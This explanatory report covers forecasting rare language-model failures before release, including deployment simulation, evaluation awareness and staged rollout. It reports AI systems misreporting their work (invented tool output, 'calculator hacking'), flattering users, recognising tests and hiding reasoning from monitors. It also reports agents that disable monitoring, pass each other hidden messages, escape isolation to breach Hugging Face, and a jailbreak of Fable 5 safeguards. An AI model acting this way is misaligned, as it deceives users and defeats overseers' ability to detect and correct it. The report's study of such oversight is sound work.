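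With the computation they saved, Angell and colleagues could measure how much wording matters. They had Grok-3 reword 309 harmful requests in 25 ways each, none meant to trick the models being tested. One request asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. Llama-3.1-8B had about a 1 in 8 million chance of answering the original harmfully, but a 28% chance with the worst rewording. For Phi-4, the probability rose from about one in a million to 19%. Direct sampling supported the general pattern. When they sent Llama 100 requests, 100 times each, 11% of the requests drew at least one harmful answer in their original wording and 61% did in their worst rewording.

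To estimate the risk for a whole topic, a developer can test many wordings. If *F*(*t*) is the share of tested queries with an elicitation probability of at most *t*, the chance that at least one of *n* new queries exceeds *t* is 1 − *F*(*t*)ⁿ. Angell and colleagues calculated this from 30% of their reworded requests and found that it closely matched the other 70%. This was easier than forecasting a deployment, because the second group was only a little more than twice the size of the first. They also apparently split the rewordings at random, so both groups would have contained versions of the same requests. The formula gives a zero chance of exceeding the highest value in the test, because *F*(*t*) is 1 there. To estimate the chance of higher values, a developer would have to fit a tail, as Jones and colleagues did.

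Importance sampling can also miss some kinds of failure. Suppose the original model gives two kinds of harmful answer, each with a probability of 1 in 20,000, and the altered model gives the first kind often but the second only once in a million answers. A test of 1,000 answers will almost certainly contain only the first kind, so the estimate will be half the true value. If the second kind does appear once, its weight is 50 and the estimate jumps to about 500 times the true value. The estimates would average out to the true value over many repeated tests, but a developer runs only one test.

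Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, try to reduce this problem by training the altered model to cover many ways of reaching the event. Unlike the steering method, theirs can start without examples of the bad behaviour. In the setting where results were easiest to verify, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as brute force for events rarer than 1 in 10 million, even counting the training. They tested it only on models with at most about 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the answers for larger models would have taken too much computing.

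Developers also have to decide whether they would rather overestimate or underestimate the failure rate. In Parulekar and Liu (2026), *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, some methods returned exactly zero for the rarest events because they never found an input that triggered one, while another tended to overestimate. The best method depended on how heavily the researchers penalised underestimates. Before an irreversible release, developers have good reason to prefer a method that errs high, because they can undo a delay but not the release.

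### Failures nobody named and uses nobody had

Both methods require someone to define the bad behaviour first. In importance sampling, a grader marks each answer 1 if it shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and the testers multiply the mark by the answer's weight. A failure outside the definition gets a 0, so it adds nothing to the estimate however many answers they sample. The extrapolation has the same gap because an elicitation probability always refers to one chosen behaviour. A developer who measured only help with weapons would get the same forecast whether or not the model had also started to flatter its users.

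The grader must also be very accurate. In the example above, the altered model refuses about half the time and the original almost always, so each refusal has a weight of about 2. If the grader wrongly marks one refusal as harmful in a sample of 1,000 answers, the error adds 0.002 to the estimate, which is 20 times the true probability. Failures that the grader misses go uncounted, as they do in ordinary trials.

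Finally, the test queries must resemble the real ones. Jones and colleagues assumed that both came from the same source and that attackers would not adapt to the model. Suppose that, after launch, one query in 100,000 comes from a new use, such as an agent working with software that did not exist during testing, and that the model has a 50% chance of failing on each of these queries. A million queries would include about ten of them and produce about five failures. In the illustrative table, the worst query among a million had a forecast 5.4% chance of failure, but the true figure would be 50%. A test of 1,000 random queries would have had a 1% chance of including the new use if it had already existed, but because it did not, no test of any size could have sampled it.

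Schwarzer and Niekum prove that two sets of queries can be almost identical by standard statistical measures and still differ by any amount in their worst cases, if the deployment is large enough. Showing that test queries resemble real ones on average is therefore not enough to estimate rare failures in deployment.

The same limit applies to tests of current commercial models. In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimated how often GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would produce extremely long answers. They did not need the models' weights and used as few as 200 queries, but they generated those queries with a mathematical procedure. Changing the procedure changed the results substantially, and they say the probabilities are for comparing models under controlled conditions, not for estimating how often the behaviour occurs in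 deployment. Replaying real conversations would be closer to actual use, but they note that it becomes imprecise for very rare behaviour.

None of these studies compared a forecast with what happened after a real release. Jones and colleagues simulated deployment with queries they had held back from the test, and the toxic prompts came from people talking to ChatGPT, not to the eleven models under study. The developer of a hosted model could make this comparison by recording its forecast before launch and then counting failures in a sample of real conversations. After an open-weight release, a developer would see only the conversations that users or other hosts chose to share.

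## Replaying past conversations with an unreleased model

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) introduced deployment simulation, in which a developer replays past conversations with an unreleased model to predict how often it will misbehave after release. The questions come from ordinary users, so the developer doesn't have to guess what people will ask. OpenAI has compared its forecasts of misbehaviour with what happened after launch for several of its own models.

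### From old conversations to a forecast

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) choose user messages at random from recent conversations with an earlier model and delete everything that follows each chosen message. The candidate model then writes the next reply under conditions as close as possible to those of the real product. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody was tracking, and the researchers add any important ones to those they track.

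Next, they freeze a set of instructions, called a grader, for each behaviour. Another model uses the grader to decide whether a reply shows that behaviour. The forecast is the share of simulated replies that the grader flags. After launch, the researchers run the same graders on real conversations with the new model and compare the share flagged with the forecast.

Because the graders stay the same, a change of grader cannot explain a gap between forecast and outcome. But the comparison would not reveal an error common to both measurements. If a grader missed half of all lies before and after launch, the forecast could match the measured rate exactly and still be half the true rate.

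In each replay, the new model writes a single reply. The old model wrote the earlier replies in the conversation, and the user never reacts to the new model's reply. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026 with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. These versions write out their reasoning (a chain of thought) before they answer. The researchers removed identifying details and used only conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. They left out business accounts, conversations with attached files and traffic from other companies' software, so the rates describe only part of what these models did.

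For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven were forbidden or harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine were forms of dishonesty, such as inventing the output of a tool. They made the forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 in retrospect. They registered forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, which they say was before the release, although OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) is dated 5 March. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The main results use the April forecasts, which came too late to inform the launch.

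### Right about direction, no better on average

Williams and colleagues compared the method with two simpler ones. One was Challenging Prompts, a test set OpenAI already used, built from conversations in which earlier models had misbehaved. Over three releases, a category of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common in 13 cases. Simulation correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of them (92%), and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%).

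Three of the six misses by Challenging Prompts were ties. Its extremism questions drew no bad replies from any of the models, so it could not predict a change. Without the ties, simulation was right in nine of ten cases and Challenging Prompts in seven. Over all 27 cases, including those with small changes, simulation was right in 20 and Challenging Prompts in 16. These comparisons rest on few cases.

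The other method was to assume that each behaviour would stay as common as it was in the previous model. For GPT-5.4, simulation beat this assumption in 11 of 20 categories but did slightly worse on average. The test of that average gave a *p*-value of 0.66, which is no evidence of an overall gain. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least this favourable to simulation would occur about 66% of the time.

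Both results can be true because assuming no change is accurate only when rates change little. Simulation came closer to the true rate than that assumption did for eight of the 11 rates that changed by a factor of 1.5 or more, but for only three of the nine that changed less. Williams and colleagues think the simulation has a fixed bias, which matters most when the true rate hardly changes.

However, a developer learns only after launch which rates moved. The comparison of directions also has an advantage over a forecast of the actual rate, because Williams and colleagues compared a simulation of the new model with a simulation of the old one, so errors common to both cancel out. If a developer instead compares the GPT-5.4 forecasts with GPT-5.2's rates in real use, the two differ by a factor of at least 1.5 in eight categories, and the real rate moved in the forecast direction in five of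 them.

The way the researchers scored the forecasts matters too. They used the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that grows as the forecast makes the observed count less probable. Let *p* be the simulated forecast, *b* the previous model's rate and *q* the observed rate, all per 100,000 replies. For rare events, the penalty for simulation minus the penalty for assuming no change is approximately

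*q* ln(*b*/*p*) + *p* − *b*.

A positive result means that simulation did worse. Four of the 20 categories show what decided the average:

| Category | GPT-5.2 rate | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 rate | Difference in penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | +99.6 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | −97.4 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | +57.0 |
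| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 | −1.4 |
| All 20 categories | | | | +64.6 |

The best and worst forecasts nearly cancel out in the total score. Simulation would have come out ahead if the fabricated facts category were excluded, but dropping a category after seeing the result would be unfair. Extremism became about five times as common but hardly affected the total, because the score gives most weight to frequent behaviours. A developer deciding on a release may care more about rare behaviours.

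The March forecasts were weaker and did not significantly beat the previous rates (*p* = 0.64) or Challenging Prompts (*p* = 0.13). The April forecasts clearly beat Challenging Prompts (*p* = 0.006), but the researchers later found that they had made an error that made Challenging Prompts look worse than it was. Correcting the error raised the *p*-value to 0.047. They do not treat the corrected result as confirmation because they had already seen the outcomes.

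Across all three releases, the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI. Forecasts and outcomes had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale. This correlation is weaker evidence of accuracy than it seems, because the rates ranged from about one to several hundred per 100,000, and a forecaster could get a high correlation just by knowing which behaviours are common.

### The calculator that looked like a search

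The largest forecasting error for GPT-5.4 concerned calculator hacking, in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the observed rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The forecast also had the wrong direction, since a developer relying on it would have expected the rate to fall by about 85% from its previous level of 11.0, and it more than tripled.

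Williams and colleagues separated two possible causes of such errors. The simulated environment may differ from the real one, for instance because a search tool returns different results, or people may have different conversations with the new model than they had with the old one. They measured the effect of the environment by replaying GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4 and comparing the result with its real rate. They measured the effect of the conversations by comparing that replay with the original forecast, which used GPT-5.2's conversations.

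Suppose a behaviour's real rate is 20, replaying the new model's own conversations gives 10, and replaying the old model's conversations gives 8. The simulated environment then accounts for a factor of 2 and the choice of conversations for a factor of 1.25, making a total error of 2.5. If the old conversations had given 16 instead, the two errors would have partly cancelled, and the forecast would have been off by a factor of only 1.25 even though the simulated environment still halved the rate.

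For GPT-5.4, the environment caused most of the large errors. With a perfect environment, the largest remaining error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the environment must account for a factor of at least eight in the calculator case. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was generating replies with different software from ChatGPT's, which they say they have since fixed. This is encouraging because engineers can repair a simulator more easily than they can predict what people will ask. But engineers can only measure the effect of using past conversations after launch, and these models were similar enough that users had little reason to change their habits.

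Rates also changed during deployment. In the typical category, they varied more from week to week within one deployment than from one model to the next, perhaps partly because OpenAI changed the models' standing instructions. There is therefore no single post-launch rate to forecast, and the researchers suggest using the most recent conversations available.

The audit's one success also involved calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The researchers later ran the audit on a simulation of that model, and it found the behaviour. They know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. An audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4 found nothing new, but it was designed to detect only behaviours that occur at least about 2.9 times per 100,000 conversations, or about 20 times in that sample. The researchers also assumed that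 the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times or more, and finding one fairly common behaviour is little evidence for that.

### Whether the model can tell it is a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's ability or tendency to recognise a test, could let the model behave well in tests and then misbehave with users. Replay should make tests harder to recognise, since a real person started the conversation for a real purpose.

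Williams and colleagues collected transcripts from real use, simulation and six groups of traditional tests, then asked separate copies of GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from real use or a test. The copies classed 98.9% to 100% of the traditional tests as tests, depending on the group, compared with 5.38% of the real conversations and 5.12% of the simulated ones. They apparently relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions. The real conversations they mistook for tests mostly came from people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

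The researchers also searched the model's reasoning for remarks about being evaluated. Such remarks appeared in 26.8% of transcripts from tests for scheming (secretly working against the developer), 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of simulated ones. Someone in the forum discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggested that the simulated figure is lower than the real one because models make such remarks when tools fail or a file changes unexpectedly, which happened less in replays without simulated tools.

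These figures are good evidence that replay removes the clues that let models recognise traditional tests, but they don't show that GPT-5.2 behaves the same in replay and in deployment. The detector judged transcripts one at a time, so it might have missed a difference that would be obvious side by side, and a model can suspect a test without writing it down. Evidence about behaviour has to come from comparing forecasts with outcomes. The calculator case shows that forecasts can be far from outcomes even when the conversations are real, because a tool that works differently in the simulation can affect a model whether or not it recognises the simulation.

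### Agents and their tools

Replay is harder for agents, because what they do next depends on what their tools return. An unreleased agent connected to live systems could delete data or leak secrets during the test, causing the harm the test is supposed to predict. Agents have already reached real systems during tests that should have been isolated. If the developer simulates the tools instead, unrealistic responses may mislead the agent or give it evidence that it is being tested.

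Williams and colleagues tried simulation on about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex, the company's coding agent. When the new model used a tool, another language model wrote the response. This simulator could consult the record of the original task and return the same result for the same command, including any failure. It could also run commands in a copy of the code as it stood at the time, look up past tool responses in a database, and access network services in read-only mode.

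In the realism test, a judge based on GPT-5.4 saw a real and a simulated version of the same task and had to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the extra materials and 49.5% of the time with all of them; 50% would mean that it was guessing. The figure depends on the judge. In later tests with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, it picked the simulated version 42% of the time for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra.

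The record of the original task helps less when the new model acts differently from the old one, but a developer most needs a realistic simulation when the new model does something the old one never tried. Read-only access is limited in a similar way, since it can show what a service contains but not how the service and its owners would react to a change.

Some forecasts for agents have nevertheless been roughly accurate. In the GPT-5.6 system card (its launch report on the model's tests), OpenAI said simulation had predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously misaligned actions more often than GPT-5.5. Monitoring of employees' real use showed increases "of similar magnitude", though the text did not give the two figures.

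The forecast for the next model was more favourable. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a simulation of 54,218 Codex tasks. A monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's runs (0.063%) for actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as disabling a monitoring system, compared with 73 (0.135%) for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a 53% reduction, but because the counts are small, sampling error alone gives a range of roughly 30% to 69%. Neither model received a flag at the highest severity, which covers actions that are part of a broader misaligned plan. If the tasks were independent and the monitor perfect, this result would put an upper bound of about 1 in 18,000 tasks on the rate of such actions.

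Evaluation awareness makes the comparison harder to interpret. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed it in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original traffic, which came from several models. GPT-6 Astra's rate was still far below the 41.1% or more that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found in its own tests of the model. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had shown awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol.

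This check cannot rule out awareness that the model kept out of its written reasoning. The same system card reports that GPT-6 Astra is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. The monitor relies on that reasoning, so fewer flags could mean better behaviour or less visible misbehaviour. METR (2026) had raised this concern in June when it assessed GPT-5.6 Sol. It wrote that a sharp drop in observed misbehaviour in future models might make it more worried, because the models might have learned to avoid detection. It thought nobody could rule this out without deep access to a company's internal systems.

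### Who has checked the forecasts since

In the GPT-5.5 system card of April 2026, OpenAI warned that its estimates from replayed ChatGPT conversations probably contained "meaningful bias". The July card for GPT-5.6 was the first chance to compare those estimates with real rates after the method was announced, but it does not include that comparison. OpenAI explained that it had changed the simulation too much for the comparison to be fair, and promised to prioritize such checks. It also published new forecasts for GPT-5.6 Sol, including one that false claims of having finished work would fall by about 30%. The alignment section of the September card for GPT-6 Astra compares one simulation with another and does not report whether the July forecasts came true.

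The reason OpenAI gave in July is understandable, but a developer that keeps improving its simulator could give the same reason every time. The developer could avoid this by also running the old version of the simulator on each new model, or by freezing the version that produced a forecast until it has checked the result.

The main evidence that the method works is still the paper's own results for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, all produced by people who worked for OpenAI. It is unclear whether any outside group has repeated the method. Outsiders do not have the private conversations, so Williams and colleagues also replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat replays also correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave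 less in a given category 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Outsiders usually cannot read a model's full reasoning either. When the graders for misaligned behaviour lost access to it, their average error rose from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, a difference that could be due to chance. An outside group could therefore use public conversations to look for large differences between models, but not to check whether a company had met a precise limit. The method may also work less well on other companies' models, because everyone in WildChat was talking to ChatGPT.

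### Rare failures and new abilities

OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The researchers had about 200,000 conversations from each of the three older models, and a behaviour at that rate would appear once on average in a sample of that size. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling risky conversations and correcting for this afterwards, as the methods for estimating rare failures do.

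Even that would miss dangers that old conversations cannot elicit. If a new model is the first that can break into a company's network by itself, few people will have asked its predecessor to do so, and those who did will have given up when it failed. Williams and colleagues say their results do not show that the method would work after a sudden jump in capabilities. The method therefore works best for a modest update to a hosted chatbot, which is also the release a developer can most easily correct.

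ChatGPT logs are a worse match for how people would use an open-weight model than for how they would use a hosted one. The logs show what people ask of a service that applies OpenAI's instructions and filters and can close their accounts. Someone who runs their own copy of a model may ask for things they would never type into ChatGPT. A developer could replay old conversations with a copy whose refusals it had removed, but the requests would still come from people who knew that a company might be reading them.

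## Staged release and observation of deployed models

A developer that cannot predict how a model will behave with millions of users can release it in stages, starting with a few thousand people and watching what happens before giving more people access. AI companies often call this iterative deployment.

The argument for staged release is that real users supply conditions that no test can. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published after the company withdrew its flattering GPT-4o update, reports that people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice more than they had the year before. Test questions written a year earlier would probably have included too few such requests.

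More testing is not always safer than a small first release. A developer that tests for another year and then launches to everybody at once still depends entirely on its tests being right. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly wrong an assessment made before operation can be. If the assessment of a model is wrong, a small first release exposes few people to the mistake. Delaying the wider release can also give defenders time to prepare.

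### What has to happen before the next step

Releasing a model in stages limits the damage only if the harm appears while few people have access, somebody notices it, and the developer can stop it before letting in more people. Suppose a developer doubles access every week, and a harm takes four weeks to detect. By the time the developer learns what happened to the first group, 16 times as many people are using the model. If it had limited access to the first group for those four weeks, it would have learned the same thing without putting anyone else at risk. Each stage should therefore last at least as long as it takes to notice a problem and act on it.

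Staged release fails against a catastrophe that no smaller incidents precede, because the first thing the developer observes is the event it wanted to avoid. It is much more useful against harms that start small, such as bad advice, or that have visible precursors, such as an agent exceeding its permissions without doing damage.

### How far a clean record supports the next step

After *n* clean interactions, the chance that the next *m* will all be clean is about *n*/(*n* + *m*), by Littlewood and Strigini's formula with a uniform prior. That chance is about 91% if the developer extends total use by 10% (*m* = 0.1*n*) and about 50% if it doubles total use (*m* = *n*).

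Under the same prior, the expected failure rate after *n* clean interactions is 1/(*n* + 2), so the developer should expect *m*/(*n* + 2) failures in the next *m* interactions. The table applies this to a model with 1 million clean interactions whose developer wants to reach a total of 10 billion.

| Growth in total use per step | Chance that a step is clean | Expected failures in a step | Steps needed |
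|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 91% | 0.1 | 97 |
| Doubling | 50% | 1 | 14 |
| Tenfold | 10% | 9 | 4 |
| All at once | 0.01% | about 10,000 | 1 |

The chance of reaching 10 billion without any failure is about 1 in 10,000 whichever row the developer chooses, because the chances for each step multiply to the same figure. Small steps only reduce the number of failures that occur before the developer next has to decide. This helps a lot if each failure does limited harm, but very little if one failure is a disaster.

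Smaller steps also make the release take longer. If each step needs a week of review, a release in 97 steps takes almost two years, while one in 14 steps takes about three months.

These percentages refer to total use, not the number of users. If 1,000 people have used a model for 30 days without a failure, another 30 days of use by the same people doubles the total, and another three days adds 10%.

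### Confidence horizons

A uniform prior is pessimistic about a system that its makers have tested thoroughly. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, offer a method for developers who can defend a more favourable prior. They wrote it for self-driving vehicles, where a company starts with a small fleet and expands it as long as no accidents happen.

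The method is a form of conservative Bayesian inference in which the assessor states only one belief, the probability that the system has no faults that could ever cause a mishap. It produces a confidence horizon, which is how much more the system can operate before the chance of avoiding any mishap falls below a chosen level.

Suppose the assessor gives an 82% chance that the system has no dangerous faults, and the system then completes a period of operation without a mishap. The risk in a second period of the same length depends on how often a faulty system would fail. A very high failure rate is hard to reconcile with the clean record, and a very low one adds little risk, so the risk is greatest in between, when a faulty system has about an even chance of surviving each period. In that case, the clean record raises the probability of no dangerous faults from 82% to 90% (0.82/(0.82 + 0.18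 × 0.5)). The remaining 10% carries an even chance of a mishap, so the total risk for the second period is about 5%.

Bishop and colleagues' figures for 95% confidence show how much depends on the starting belief:

| Initial probability of no dangerous faults | Further operation, as a multiple of past operation | Further time, as a multiple of past time, if the fleet grows steadily |
|---|---|---|
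| 95% | 100 | 9.05 |
| 92% | 5 | 1.45 |
| 82% | 1 | 0.41 |
| 50% | 0.2 | 0.10 |
| 7% | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Assessors can be 95% confident about 100 times as much operation as they have observed only if they were about 95% confident before observing any. A clean record adds more confidence over short horizons. An assessor who starts at only 50% can still justify 20% more operation, observe the result, and calculate again.

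The last column is lower because a growing fleet completes the same amount of operation in less time. With a constant fleet and a starting belief of 92%, two months without a mishap support another ten. If new vehicles arrive at a steady rate, total operation grows with the square of time, so a further five times as much operation takes √6 − 1, or 1.45, times as long as the period already observed. A sudden expansion shortens the horizon further. In one of Bishop and colleagues' examples, a fourfold rise in production after five years cuts it from 7.2 years to 4.5.

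Use of a new AI model can grow faster than any car fleet. If it doubles every month, cumulative use roughly doubles too, and an allowance of five times past use would run out in about 2.6 months (log₂ 6), however long the clean record is. The developer would have to keep reviewing the decision indefinitely.

The calculation assumes that every use has the same chance of a mishap, that mishaps are independent, and that neither the system nor the way people use it changes. Bishop and colleagues think these conditions may well hold for a vehicle that does a fixed job in a mine or factory. For cars on public roads, they recommend the method only for the early period, partly because manufacturers keep updating the software. They also warn that a record from summer driving does not support a forecast for winter. A single mishap removes all the confidence the method had built up.

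Salako and Muhammad describe later work that lets an assessor count safe operation before an update as evidence for the updated system's safety, if there is reason to believe the update improved the system. Salako and Zhao found that more failure-free runs never reduce confidence in a system that may be free of faults, but that this confidence levels off below certainty if the runs' outcomes may be linked.

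The hardest assumption to defend for a frontier model is that it might have no dangerous faults. Bishop and colleagues allow a weaker assumption, that the failure rate is below some very small limit, but this works only while total use is low enough that a failure at that rate would be unlikely. Suppose a developer is 92% confident that its model fails at most once in a billion interactions. Over the next 10 million interactions, that rate would add a risk of about 1%, which the developer could ignore. Over the next billion, it would add 63%. To justify that much use, the developer would need new evidence for a lower limit, which Bishop and colleagues suggest seeking by continuing other kinds of verification during operation.

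The 92% could be badly wrong. Bishop and colleagues mention two systems that had serious faults despite expensive verification. Early Space Shuttle software had a 1 in 67 chance per flight of failing to start properly, and the first Ariane 5 control system was certain to destroy the rocket.

### Four releases between 2025 and 2026

Before launching the April 2025 GPT-4o update, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small group of users and comparing their reactions with those of other users. The group liked the new version, and OpenAI's other tests generally looked good, but none of its launch tests measured flattery. OpenAI began the rollout on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. ChatGPT had about 500 million active users at the time, according to Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong*. By Sunday, OpenAI could see that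 the model was not behaving as intended, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Full deployment revealed within three days a problem that the trial with a small group had missed. The trial missed it because OpenAI measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI also believes that it made the problem worse by training the model partly on users' thumbs-up ratings, the same kind of signal it relied on in the trial. The company has since said that it will block launches over concerns it cannot measure precisely, and will sometimes add a trial stage for volunteers.

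On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced that it would give Claude Mythos Preview only to selected technology and cybersecurity companies because it feared the model's hacking abilities. About 40 organisations got access. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described Anthropic as the first AI company to take this approach with a new model, though Techzine, a technology news site, notes that OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019 over fears of misinformation. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) reports that OpenAI planned to offer its own hacking tools more widely, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams after identity checks.

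The restricted release gave defenders a head start and let Anthropic see what skilled, cooperative organisations could do with the model. It could show little about what criminals would do, because Anthropic had chosen the users. OpenAI's larger group would provide more varied evidence but would also be more likely to include someone with bad intentions. KBC, the Kenyan broadcaster, reports that Anthropic released a version of Mythos to the public several months later.

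That public version was Claude Fable 5, which had safeguards meant to limit its hacking abilities. Researchers at Amazon found a way around some of them. On 12 June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off every foreign national, including its own foreign employees, from Fable 5 and the more restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that complying meant disabling both models for all customers. The company had no reliable way to check whom the order covered, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day with wider safety margins. An older model, Opus 4.8, would now take over some routine tasks, including coding, according to the risk-intelligence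 company RANE (2026).

A developer that hosts its own model can therefore switch it off for everyone almost at once and bring it back with changes. But this suspension happened because outside researchers found the weakness and a government decided how to respond, not because anyone watched users and found harm. It is also unclear how much risk the suspension removed. Techzine considered the bypass minor, because less capable models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same security holes. Every customer lost access for more than two weeks, which could make a developer slower to withdraw a model on weak evidence next time.

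In September 2026, OpenAI widened access to GPT-6 Astra, the first model it had rated "Critical" for hacking. It gave the model's full hacking abilities only to a small group that included the US government and organisations protecting critical infrastructure, and began offering a version with stronger safeguards to paying customers. Some cybersecurity customers got this version on 3 September and other paying customers were to follow, but people on the free and cheapest plans did not get access, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI begins rollout of new powerful AI model GPT-6 Astra*.

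Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI would extend Astra's full abilities to more people once it was confident that the model had "the right calibration". That condition doesn't specify a number of clean interactions, a minimum period or the events that would stop the expansion, so an outsider cannot tell whether OpenAI has met it. A vague condition is also easier to relax under pressure. TechRadar's *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity* reports that customers complained about the staggered rollout, and that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised and promised broader access soon. OpenAI did resist commercial pressure later that month, when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra.

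Even with a precise condition, changes to the safeguards would have been a further problem. OpenAI expected Astra's safeguards to interrupt more legitimate work at launch than it ultimately wanted, and planned to adjust them. If a developer relaxes safeguards while adding users, its clean record comes from a stricter system than the one the new users get. This violates the assumption in Bishop and colleagues' calculation that the system stays the same.

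### Harm before the first release

During internal use in July 2026, OpenAI's models caused harm that nobody could fully undo. This first stage can look safe because the developer controls the model and can stop it at any time. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how several models escaped their isolation during internal hacking tests, reached the internet and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release was responsible for most of the intrusion. The models obtained a limited amount of private data and copied some private test material into a public dataset. OpenAI could stop the tests and quarantine the research model, but it could not recall anything that outsiders had already copied from the dataset.

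Warning signs had been appearing for two months. Agents that were supposed to work separately began leaving each other messages on 12 May, and one reached the internet on 26 May. A team at OpenAI noticed such behaviour in late May, but the leaders who responded to a related security problem on 5 July did not know how significant it was, and the hacking tests resumed. By 11 July, agents were inside Hugging Face's systems. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, three days before an OpenAI alarm led the company to investigate. *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (Axios, 2026) also concludes that OpenAI missed several signs or failed to act on them.

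Staged release relies on problems appearing early and somebody noticing them, and both happened here. The tests continued anyway because the people who could have stopped them did not understand what their colleagues had found.

According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks, strengthened the isolation of test systems and restricted their internet access. It also extended automatic monitoring to all training by trial and error and all tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Before the incident, monitoring had covered only some of this work. The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* reports that nobody had been monitoring the model that escaped. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI told reporters that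 the safeguards were not a direct reaction to this incident alone, since Astra's hacking abilities also required them.

Under the new rules, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting suspicious activity. For the most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm. In July, more than a week passed between the break-in and the company's investigation, so the new target is a large improvement if the monitor recognises the behaviour. However, monitoring adds about 20% to the computing the monitored work needs, which gives developers a reason to limit it.

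OpenAI believes the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. The company had reduced safeguards in the tests to find out what the models could do. The stage with the fewest users therefore had the weakest protection, and a developer needs to justify that stage in advance as well.

OpenAI also used the July incident to design a new test, which placed tempting targets around hard or impossible tasks to see whether a model would attack them instead of doing the work. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the targets in 56% of runs, and Astra never did. The test supports the case for learning from experience, but Astra's result mainly shows that the new model is less likely to repeat a known failure.

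### What a developer cannot see after launch

The developer of a hosted model can see conversations, but usually not their consequences. It may know that somebody asked about a medicine without knowing whether they took it. Many harms also go unreported. People who enjoy flattery do not complain about it, criminals do not report that a model helped them, and their victims rarely know which model was involved. This weakens the zero-failure bound, as a poor grader does. If only 1 in 100 harmful outcomes reaches the developer, the bound is 100 times as high.

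Delay reduces the evidence in a similar way. Suppose a certain harm takes six months to become visible and use doubles every month. Then only 1 in 64 of the interactions so far is old enough for its harm to have shown, and only those count toward the clean record. If the developer allows another month of doubling, the uniform prior gives a 1/65 chance, or about 1.5%, that the new interactions will all be harmless. Counting every interaction so far as clean would wrongly give 50%.

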